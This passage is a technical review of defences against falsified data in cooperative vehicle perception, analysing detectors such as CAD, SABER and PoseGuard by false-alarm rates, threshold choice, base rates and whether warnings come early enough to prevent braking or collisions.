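Wrongly excluding an honest vehicle also weakens later decisions. If three of five vehicles are honest, they can outvote the two dishonest ones, but excluding one honest vehicle leaves a tie.

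### Letting vehicles mark what they are unsure of

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called TrustReflect, which lets a vehicle mark parts of its own view as uncertain. Each vehicle applies the detector's scoring rule to its own data, finds regions that would look suspicious to others, and sends a mask of those regions with its message. Receivers then ignore the marked regions when they score the vehicle and fuse its data. The method needs one extra message field and no retraining.

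With MATE, a vehicle compares its own list of tracked objects with the combined list. With MADE, it looks for parts of its own feature map that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. In the tests, a vehicle marked a region after disagreeing with the majority there for two frames in a row, and it kept the mark until the ten-frame run ended.

Marking reduced the penalties. With the worst deceptive object for each detector on OPV2V, MATE's rate fell from 88% to 29%, MADE's from 52% to 9%, LUCIA's from 57% to 10% and CAD's from 51% to 0.5%. When there was no attack, MATE's rates fell from 13–28% to 10–17%, LUCIA's fell to 8–11%, and MADE's fell to about 7%.

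The gains in AP were smaller. CAD gained 2 to 3 points and LUCIA 1 to 6, but MATE's AP changed by about a point or less in either direction. MATE also kept the largest share of wrongful penalties because it adds up evidence over the whole run, so contradictions in the frames before marking begins still count against the honest vehicle.

A dishonest sender can also avoid blame by marking a region it has falsified as uncertain, which protects its trust score. Receivers drop marked regions, so the sender cannot insert a phantom this way. It can still withhold what it sees, and the ego vehicle cannot tell its mark from an honest one. Liu and colleagues left this strategy outside their threat model.

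Relying on the majority could also cause an honest vehicle's correct report to be discarded. In the TrustFlip tests, the honest vehicle failed to detect an object that others saw, so leaving out its view of that spot improved the combined view. At the junction, the oncoming car might be the only vehicle to detect the pedestrian in front of the van, while two others with poorer views wrongly report the crossing as clear. After two frames of disagreement, the oncoming car would mark the crossing as uncertain, and the ego vehicle would discard the only correct report.

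## Choosing the alarm threshold: false alarms per hour, rare attacks and waiting for confirmation

At ten frames a second, a car checks 36,000 LiDAR frames an hour. A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 3% per frame would raise 1,080 false alarms in that hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. At 5%, it would raise 1,800. Many published rates count boxes or collaborators instead of frames, and then the hourly figure also depends on how many of those there are. The table assumes 20 normal boxes and four honest collaborators in every frame:

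| One case is | FPR | Checks an hour | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame | 3% | 36,000 | 1,080 |
| A frame | 5% | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| A box | 3% | 720,000 | 21,600 |
| A collaborator in one frame (MADE) | 5.5% | 144,000 | 7,920 |
| A collaborator in one frame (CP-Guard+) | 0.09% | 144,000 | 130 |

CAD's 2% to 3% for phantoms probably belongs in the row for boxes, because Zhang and colleagues labelled individual boxes as right or wrong, although they pooled the results over whole frames.

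False alarm rates for detectors with memory cannot be scaled up by multiplication in this way. SABER flagged 0.6% to 1.5% of honest vehicles after one second of ordinary driving, but a low trust score persists, so one mistake could affect dozens of frames. Liu and colleagues also reset every vehicle's history after 30 frames, so their tests cannot show whether an honest vehicle's score would drift below the threshold over an hour.

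A false-alarm rate depends on the unit used to count it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers a different kind of alarm, meant to predict when drivers will take over from an automated system. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of time intervals, the measured rate was 5.3% of intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows that contain them. According to the paper, neither number is a rate per hour of driving.

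### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and an FPR of 3%, and an attacker falsifies one frame in 10,000. Among 10,000 frames, the detector raises on average 0.8 correct alarms and 300 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any share p of attacked frames:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here precision is 0.27%, so about one alarm in 376 is correct. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 0.33%, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise it to 2.6%.

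Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intrusions on computer networks. In his example, an installation produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false positive rate (FPR) had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had FPRs of around 1 in 100.

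The same detector looks excellent on a test set where half the frames are attacked, with a precision of 96%. In the V2X-Sim tests of MADE by Zhao and colleagues, one of the three collaborators was always malicious, so about 90% of MADE's alarms were correct against the strongest attack. If one message in 10,000 were malicious, with the same TPR and FPR, only 0.17% of the alarms would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common normal cases are.

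Nobody knows the value of p for cooperative perception. A rate of one frame in 10,000 means one every 17 minutes, which is surely far too high for ordinary roads, so the real precision would be even lower.

Precision is higher if the check is meant to catch any false box, whatever the cause, because perception software makes mistakes far more often than attackers strike. If one box in 100 is false, the same TPR and FPR per box give a precision of 21%. That could be good enough for a car deciding how much to rely on a box, but not for one deciding whether to report a neighbour as an attacker.

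### Requiring three alarms in five frames

A car does not have to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because responding to every signal is expensive when attackers are rare. The simplest version for a car is a vote over recent frames. If a single frame sets off the alarm with probability q, and frames are independent, the chance of at least three alarms in five frames is:

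10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

Suppose an alarm requires at least three flagged frames out of five, and frames are flagged independently. If a normal frame has a 3% chance of being flagged, a group of five normal frames has a 0.026% chance of raising an alarm, which gives about nine false alarms an hour. These would come from five or six separate episodes, since one cluster of errors can satisfy the rule in several overlapping groups. If an attacked frame has an 80% chance of being flagged, a group of five attacked frames has a 94% chance of raising an alarm. If one group in 10,000 is attacked throughout, precision rises from 0.27% with single-frame alarms to about 27%.

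The vote raises the detection rate only if the detector already catches more than half of the attacked frames. A TPR of 50% stays at 50%, and a TPR of 40% falls to 32%. The attack must also last long enough. The multi-frame attacks on shifted objects that Zhang and colleagues tested covered three frames, so the rule would need an alarm in all three. A detector that catches 80% of frames would then confirm about half of such attacks, and one that catches 50% would confirm one in eight.

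### Errors that last for many frames

The hundredfold drop in false alarms requires errors to be independent from one frame to the next, but many causes of false alarms persist. A sender whose clock is off by 100 milliseconds will still be wrong in the next frame. A distant car that gets only a few laser points will still be distant half a second later, and a badly placed box around it may stay badly placed.

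Suppose such a cause is present in 2.5% of frames and sets off the alarm in 90% of them, while scattered errors bring the overall FPR to 3%. The vote lowers the rate only to 2.5%, or about 890 frames an hour instead of nine. If each cause lasts two seconds, the car has about 45 separate false alarms an hour.

CAD's synchronisation test used intermittent random delays, so it does not establish how CAD would behave under a constant clock offset.

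*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, calculates the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors from the probabilities of errors in single frames, but the formula that links them changes with the conditions. In rain or snow, for example, a system can mislocate an oncoming car in one frame after another and so misjudge its speed.

Liu and colleagues found that most errors on OPV2V were brief, which would favour a vote across frames. However, they counted each unbroken run of errors once, whatever its length. If 90 runs last one frame and 10 last 30 frames, 90% of the runs are short, but the long ones contain 77% of the wrong frames. A vote removes only the short runs, so most of the wrong frames would remain.

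### What continuous driving has shown

The published tests of CAD, MADE, SABER and PoseGuard use short clips and give no false alarm rate over continuous driving. CAD's 300 phantom scenarios, at ten frames each, total five minutes, all under attack. A detector that raised no false alarms in five minutes of normal driving could still average up to 36 an hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one an hour takes at least three hours without a false alarm.

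The nearest measurements come from monitors for other hazards. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, tested a monitor that detects breaches of social driving rules, such as failing to yield to an ambulance. Its alarm switches on at a strict threshold and off at a more lenient one, so small fluctuations have no effect. Over 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, this filter cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, or from about 2,980 flagged frames an hour to about 350 at ten frames a second. If the errors were independent, a three-in-five vote would have cut them from 8.29% to 0.50%, but the filters differ enough that this comparison is only rough.

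Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count events instead of frames. They treat a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is false if no predicted collision occurs during it or in the next three seconds. Their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planning software, at one false event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. They write that their 50 minutes of recorded driving are too short to measure a rate such as one an hour, which would matter for deployment.

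### Gathering evidence without a fixed vote

SABER waits for confirmation in a more flexible way. For each pair of a vehicle and an object, it keeps a running sum, a method known as CUSUM. The sum rises when the vehicle's report conflicts with what SABER expects, falls when it does not, and never goes below zero:

after a conflict: S ← S + ln(p₁ / p₀)

otherwise: S ← max(0, S + ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)))

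p₀ is the frequency of conflicts in clean data, and p₁ is the higher frequency that SABER should detect. With p₀ at 3% and p₁ at 50%, a conflict adds 2.81 to the running total and a frame without one subtracts 0.66. The total would reach a limit of 8 after three conflicts in a row, or after four if one conflict-free frame interrupts them.

Liu and colleagues take the highest sum in each clean window and set the limit so that only a small, fixed share of windows reach it. This avoids the independence assumption, because the highest sums include the effect of any lasting errors in the clean data. If the share is 1% of three-second windows, SABER would examine each collaborator more closely about 12 times an hour.

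Waiting has a price, as their late-fusion tests with one falsified object show. FPR here is the share of honest vehicles in the attacked scenes that SABER flagged:

| Attack length | Phantom: TPR | Phantom: FPR | Missing: TPR | Missing: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 1.2% | 0.6% | 75.3% | 3.1% |
| 7 frames | 26.6% | 5.0% | 88.7% | 2.8% |
| 10 frames | 100% | 5.6% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| 20 frames | 98.4% | 7.5% | 93.2% | 6.8% |

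SABER detects a missing object faster than a new phantom because other vehicles have usually reported the object for some time, so SABER is already confident that it exists. With a new phantom, SABER starts out neutral and gives contradictions almost no weight until the witnesses' evidence builds up. False alarms also rose with time instead of averaging out, because evidence against honest vehicles builds up in the same way. In intermediate fusion, the false positive rate stayed at about 2% or lower throughout.

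### The cheapest threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If M is the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, the average cost per case is:

cost = p × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − p) × FPR × A

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both TPR and FPR. This is worthwhile as long as the extra detections save more than the extra false alarms cost. The best threshold is where the two balance, which is the point on the ROC curve with this slope:

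slope = ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

Take an invented detector whose curve is TPR = FPR^0.1. It has an AUC of 0.91 and a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 3%. With one attacked frame in 10,000, two cost ratios give very different answers:

| A miss costs as much as | Best slope | FPR | TPR | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 100 | 0.046% | 46% | 17 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 1 | 7.7% | 77% | 2,800 |

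The detector and its AUC are the same in both rows. For the lower ratio, only the part of the ROC curve with an FPR below 0.1% matters. A test with 300 normal cases cannot measure that part, because a single false alarm already gives an FPR of 0.33%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends comparing ROC curves only up to an FPR that is tolerable in practice.

For CAD's published results, Zhang and colleagues probably chose the thresholds with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, which lie where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. By the formula, that choice is optimal when half the cases are attacked and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. With one attacked case in 10,000, it is optimal only if a miss is about 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

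Some detectors are not worth running at their published settings. At a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 3%, acting on the alarms is better than ignoring them only if a missed attack does more than about 375 times as much harm as a false alarm. The vote lowers this ratio to about 3 if errors are independent, but only to about 260 with the lasting errors in the earlier example.

### Different thresholds for phantom and missing objects

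The costs depend on what the car does after an alarm. Suppose the ego vehicle deletes a box that it suspects of being a phantom, and adds an obstacle where it suspects that an object is missing. The costs of the two checks are then reversed:

| Check | A miss leads to | A false alarm leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | Needless braking | A real vehicle deleted from the picture |
| Missing object | A possible collision | Needless braking |

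The phantom check therefore needs a strict threshold that produces few false alarms, while the check for missing objects can use a looser one. If the car responded to a suspected phantom cautiously, for example by slowing down gently until its own sensors had a clear view, false alarms would do less harm and the phantom check could use a looser threshold too.

Simulations support treating missed objects as serious errors. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds during highway driving, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Buerkle and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms are a problem even when nobody gets hurt, because they make the automated system available less of the time.

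Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure phantoms by the total speed a car loses by reacting to them, and missing objects by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid a collision. Scales like these could replace the fixed costs A and M, since a phantom 80 metres away in another lane does almost no harm.

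### Checking only objects near the planned path

In recordings from two real driving datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for mattering to the car. If the same share of a detector's false alarms were unimportant, ignoring them would cut 1,080 false alarms an hour to between 76 and 380.

If PoseGuard's path filter leaves two of 20 boxes to check, an FPR of 3% per box produces 2,160 false alarms an hour instead of 21,600. Precision also rises if attackers target objects that affect driving, because the same attacks are then concentrated in a tenth of the boxes. This raises p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and precision from 0.27% to 2.6%.

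The reduction in false alarms may be larger or smaller in practice. Distant boxes are often the least accurate, so filtering them out could remove more than their share of false alarms. But the false alarms that remain matter most, because they concern objects that the car would brake for. Zhang and colleagues tested PoseGuard's last step on its own, so the filter's effect on its FPR is unknown.

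Filtering by path is harder for missing objects because they have no box and therefore no predicted path. A car would have to check every solid region near its own route, including stationary ones, such as a pedestrian waiting in front of a parked van.

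## Whether the warning comes early enough to prevent braking or a collision

An alarm can prevent harm only if it leaves the car enough time to respond. Whether it does depends on how quickly the detector raises the alarm, how long the car waits for confirmation, how fast the car is going and what it does next. Most tests of detectors leave out the car's response.

### Where the time goes

A LiDAR that scans ten times a second may take up to 100 milliseconds to reach a given place. Zhang and colleagues measured a further 92 milliseconds from scan to alarm for CAD, using an in-vehicle computer and recorded network traces. Sending the maps takes about 10 milliseconds of this and comparing them about 15, so drawing them probably takes most of the time. The result for one scan is ready just before the next scan ends.

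PoseGuard's run time of less than 5 milliseconds per frame is not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on a server, and it seems to cover only the time to compare feature patches, not the time the perception software takes to compute them.

Waiting for more frames to confirm an attack can take longer than all the computing. If a rule requires three flagged frames out of five, the warning comes at least two frames after the first flagged one. The planning software and the brakes then need time to react.

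| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the scan to reach the spot | 0 to 100 ms |
| CAD, from scan to alarm | 92 ms |
| Three-in-five vote | At least 200 ms more |
| Planner and brakes | About 100 ms (assumed) |

The calculations below assume that CAD and the car's response take 0.2 seconds in total, with no vote. This is optimistic because real brakes may take longer to reach full force.

### How much warning a car needs

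Suppose a stationary obstacle is missing from the fused picture, and the ego vehicle is driving towards it at speed v. When the alarm comes, the car would hit the obstacle in T seconds, so the distance left is v × T. The car covers v × d during the delay d, and then needs v² / 2a to stop at a deceleration of a. It stops in time if:

v × d + v² / 2a ≤ v × T

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest speed from which it can stop:

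v ≤ 2a(T − d)

With hard braking of 6 m/s², an assumed value for a dry road, this gives the following limits for warnings of 2.1 and 1.5 seconds:

| Warning | Car brakes after 0.2 s | Car brakes after 0.4 s, with a vote | Driver brakes after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 82 km/h | 73 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 56 km/h | 48 km/h | No time to brake |

The last column assumes that the alarm goes to a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. Warnings of this length are therefore useful mainly to a car that brakes by itself.

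Each extra frame of waiting lowers the limit by 4.3 km/h. Road condition matters more. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limits in the first column fall to 41 and 28 km/h.

An alarm that comes too late to avoid a collision can still make it less severe. A car travelling at 70 km/h with 1.5 seconds of warning would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

The formula doesn't cover every situation. A car that crosses the ego vehicle's path may be gone before the ego vehicle arrives, so slowing slightly could be enough. For a slower car ahead in the same lane, the speed difference matters rather than the ego vehicle's full speed.

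### Warning times at Mcity

The only warning times for CAD on data from real cars come from the eight Adv-MCity scenarios. Zhang and colleagues ran the perception results through Apollo, Baidu's driving software, to see how an automated car would react to the false information. They describe two of the scenarios in detail.

In the first case, the ego vehicle turns right on a green light while the dishonest car waits on another road. With early fusion, a phantom car whose path crossed the ego vehicle's appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. The phantom was in the ego vehicle's blind spot, but the third connected car could see that area and identified the anomaly 15 metres from the ego vehicle.

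Whether 15 metres is enough depends on how gently the planner brakes. From 30 km/h, a car needs about 6 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², but 17 metres at a comfortable 2 m/s². A planner that brakes gently would already have begun to slow down for the phantom when the alarm came.

In the second scenario, the ego vehicle pulls out of a parking place into a lane where another car is approaching from behind. The approaching car was missing from the shared perception results until the last five of 50 frames, which was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. CAD had found a cluster of points with no bounding box around it and raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

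That is a comfortable margin, because a car leaving a parking place is slow. By the formula, a car travelling at 20 km/h needs only 0.7 seconds of warning. The limit of 82 km/h is an extrapolation from this result, and no test has shown a 2.1-second warning at that speed.

For the other scenarios, the paper's main text gives 1.5 seconds as the minimum time between the alarm and the collision or hard braking, but the appendix gives it as the average. If the average is right and covers all eight scenarios, including the one with 2.1 seconds, the other seven average about 1.4 seconds, and some warnings must be shorter than 1.5 seconds. A warning of 0.8 seconds, for example, would be enough only at speeds up to 26 km/h.

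These eight scenarios show that CAD can raise an alarm before the harm occurs, on real sensor data and with real radio delays, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so. They come from only four traffic scenes, each used once with a phantom car and once with a missing car, and a third connected car was always present. Even if they were independent samples of ordinary traffic, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

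The results do not show whether the warning would prevent braking or a collision. Each recording lasts five seconds, and the recorded car follows its original path whatever the software decides. Zhang and colleagues compared the time of the alarm with the time of the predicted harm, but did not test how Apollo would drive after receiving the alarm.

### Shifted objects in a driving simulation

Zhang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator in 2026, so the ego vehicle's decisions changed what happened next. The ego vehicle ran its own perception, tracking, path prediction and cruise control, and its only collaborator was the attacker. The attack shifted objects by no more than half a metre per frame.

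In 12 runs, the false picture moved a car from the next lane towards the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked on a clear road in nine of them. It lost 11.7 km/h on average, or 52% of its speed, within a second. That is an average deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², firm but well short of emergency braking. In the worst case, the ego vehicle slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h, while in another it slowed only to 18 km/h.

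In ten other runs, a stopped car partly blocked the ego vehicle's lane, but the false picture showed it out of the way. In four of these runs, the ego vehicle braked late, and its time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the ego vehicle was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. Two of the collisions occurred at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

At 22 km/h, a car that responds within 0.2 seconds can still stop if the warning comes 0.7 seconds before impact, so it could have avoided a collision despite most of these delays by braking hard at once. At 60 km/h it would need 1.6 seconds, and the same delays would lead to a collision.

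The attack often failed at a later stage of the driving software. In some runs, the shifted car appeared too far ahead for the cruise control to respond to it. In others, the software resumed tracking the stopped car correctly between falsified frames, and the ego vehicle stopped safely. A missed attack therefore doesn't always cause harm, and some correct alarms are for attacks that would have had no effect.

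PoseGuard flagged all 22 runs, including the ones in which the attack had no effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report any run in which the ego vehicle acted on the alarm, so the result doesn't show whether the alarm can prevent braking or a collision. They also don't say when in each run the alarm came, and the formula can't be applied without that time.

The perfect score of 22 out of 22 would be more convincing alongside a set of runs without an attack. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second. If PoseGuard checked one object per frame at its usual false positive rate of 5%, with independent errors, it would raise at least one false alarm within one second in 64% of normal runs and within three seconds in 95%. If a single flagged frame was enough to count a run as detected, a detector that flagged 5% of frames at random could have come close to the same score.

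### Needless braking can start before the alarm

A warning about a missing object can prevent a collision if it comes while the car can still brake in time. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, the last such moment is 1.4 seconds before the collision. A warning 2.1 seconds before the collision leaves 0.7 seconds, or seven frames, to confirm the alarm. A warning at 1.5 seconds leaves one frame, which isn't enough for a three-in-five vote.

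The planner receives a phantom object in the same frame as the other detected objects and may start braking within a frame or two. CAD's alarm for that frame arrives almost a full frame later, and a confirmed alarm takes at least two more frames, so there is no spare time to wait for confirmation.

SABER needed about ten frames to reliably catch the sender of a new phantom in late fusion. A car braking at 6 m/s² for that whole time would slow by 22 km/h. Liu and colleagues warn that attacks lasting only one or two frames may end before SABER reacts.

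The alarm can still shorten the braking. Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react:

| The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for | Speed lost | Gap lost before the driver behind reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6.5 km/h | 2.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 21.6 km/h | 6.0 m |

An alarm after 0.3 seconds would reduce a dangerous event to an unpleasant jolt. For a phantom object, speed therefore matters more than certainty, as long as the car can respond safely to a possible false alarm.

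Shifted objects probably leave a little more time for a warning than phantoms, because their effect builds up over several frames. In their 2026 tests on recorded scenes, Zhang and colleagues checked the danger about a second after the last falsified frame. But the buildup also means that the false positions remain in the car's track of the object after the false data stops. To undo the error, the car would have to remove them, not just ignore the sender from then on.

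### What the car can do after an alarm

Four responses come up in discussions of these detectors, and they fail in different ways:

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspicious box | Braking for a phantom ends | A real vehicle disappears from the picture |
| Use only the car's own sensors | All false data disappears, and so do honest vehicles' views | The car loses sight of its blind spots |
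| Exclude the sender | The false data stops, if the detector chose the right sender | The car loses an honest view, perhaps the only one of some place |
| Slow down | The car gains time to check | The car brakes slightly for nothing |

Deleting a suspicious box is suitable only when the attack has added a phantom object. If the attack has hidden an object, there is no box to delete. If it has shifted a real car's box by half a metre, deleting the box removes a real car from the ego vehicle's perception, even though the alarm was correct. It is safer to replace the suspicious box with the ego vehicle's own detection, if it can see the object.

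Falling back on the ego vehicle's own sensors would have helped in the parking scenario at Mcity, where its LiDAR had points on the approaching car. In the right-turn scenario, it would have removed the phantom but also left the ego vehicle with no information about the blind spot. Zhang and colleagues consider discarding other vehicles' data whenever the ego vehicle's own sensors are good enough, but say that doing this reliably without losing hidden objects is an open problem.

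*CoSel* (2026) gives an idea of how much warning time is lost in the fallback. It describes a driving system that uses roadside LiDAR data to check whether the path its planner chose is safe. In 30 simulated scenarios with a real conflict and no attack, the system flagged the danger a median of 1.6 seconds ahead with the roadside data and 1.2 seconds ahead without it. It missed three conflicts with the data and five without. By the formula, losing 0.4 seconds lowers the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time from 60 to 43 km/h.

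The same paper shows that a timely warning doesn't always prevent a collision. In a set of deliberately hard scenarios, 17 collisions remained, and in 14 of them the system had intervened in the three seconds before impact. Thirteen of the 17 involved pedestrians. In nine of those, the pedestrian hit the side of the moving car, and in the other four the car had almost stopped. The simulated pedestrians followed a script and did not react to the car, so some real pedestrians would have avoided it.

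*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which vehicles vote on each other's honesty and a central authority decides who may take part. The system bans a misbehaving vehicle in 58 seconds or less on average. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 800 metres in 58 seconds, so the ban protects other cars in later encounters.

For a faster response during the current encounter, the authority can mark a vehicle "untrusted." Other cars then keep checking its data but don't use it for driving. They also compare messages from different senders and discard those that disagree with the majority. In simulated traffic with 1% faulty and 1% malicious vehicles, adding the untrusted state cut the share of bad messages that got through from 0.57% to 0.04%. The system still blocked 0.29% of good messages.

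An honest vehicle can also recover from the untrusted state because its data keeps receiving votes, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if untrusted vehicles were banned. However, the results are message counts from a traffic simulation and don't measure collisions or braking.

Before an alarm is confirmed, gentle braking is the only reasonable response. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might get a warning 1.5 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. After the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, it waits another 0.2 seconds for a vote on whether the alarm is right. If it keeps its speed during the vote and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 11 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the vote and then at 6 m/s², it stops 15 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the vote doesn't confirm the alarm, the gentle braking has slowed the car by 1.4 km/h.

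Slowing down for one alarm does little harm, but at a false positive rate of 3% per frame the car would slow down every few seconds, which passengers would notice and following drivers would have to deal with. If the attack adds a phantom object, slowing down also achieves part of the attacker's aim. Slowing down is therefore better suited to attacks that hide real objects, or to phantoms that the ego vehicle's own sensors will soon be able to check.

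### Tests that let the alarm change the driving

The published tests of CAD, SABER and PoseGuard don't show that the detectors prevent harm, because they don't connect the alarm to driving software and count collisions and hard braking with and without it. Liu and colleagues ran a CARLA simulation in which removing an oncoming car from what the ego vehicle perceived led to a collision during a left turn, but the simulation did not include SABER. They write that their results do not guarantee collision avoidance.

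*SafeCoop* comes closest, although its vehicles share descriptions in natural language instead of LiDAR data. Its defence has three parts. One screens the content of each message, one compares it with what the ego vehicle sees, and one compares all the senders with each other and with their earlier messages. It discards messages from senders that look malicious before they affect the driving. The tests covered 32 critical scenarios in CARLA with four connected vehicles:

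| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.9 | 72.1% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No messages | 34.7 | 55.7% | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| False messages, no defence | 30.3 | 42.6% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| False messages, with defence | 51.3 | 62.5% | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The defence recovered most of the lost score, and much of the gain came from the cars getting further along the route. This suggests that the false messages mainly made the cars stop or drive badly, and that the defence undid some of that effect.

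The effect on collisions is much smaller. With the defence, vehicle collisions fell from 0.55 to 0.49. If the figure is an average per scenario, that is about two fewer collisions in 32 scenarios, which could easily be chance. When the attacker replayed or delayed old messages, vehicle collisions rose with the defence, from 0.58 to 0.62. The paper gives no count of hard braking.

Cars that received no messages and relied on their own sensors had almost twice as many vehicle collisions as cars that received false messages, perhaps partly because they got further and had more chances to collide. In these scenarios, switching off cooperation after every alarm could do more harm than the attack.

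The evidence is weakest on timing. When the message content was false, the defence took 1.55 seconds on average to first identify an attacker. The large language model behind it also needed about one second of computing per check, but the simulator paused while it worked, so this delay did not affect the cars. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. *SafeCoop* puts the requirement for real-time use at 20 to 500 milliseconds, which none of the tested models met. CAD and PoseGuard are much faster, so a similar test with one of them might give better results, particularly on collisions.

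*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) offers a way to score such a test, although it includes no attacks. It compares perception systems by how a simulated car brakes when it relies on them. A fixed program steers the car along 155 CARLA routes, three times each with different traffic, and a controller brakes based on what the perception system reports. The simulator provides the true position of every object, so the researchers can count how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it began to brake hard for no reason. Missing objects cause the first error, and phantom objects cause the second.

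The same routes could be run with and without an attack, and with the alarm connected or ignored. The runs without an attack are needed to show how many hard brakes and collisions the false alarms cause. The test would need hundreds of runs. In the simulation with shifted objects, the ego vehicle braked needlessly in nine of 12 runs. If a connected alarm had cut that to five of 12, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the alarm had no effect.
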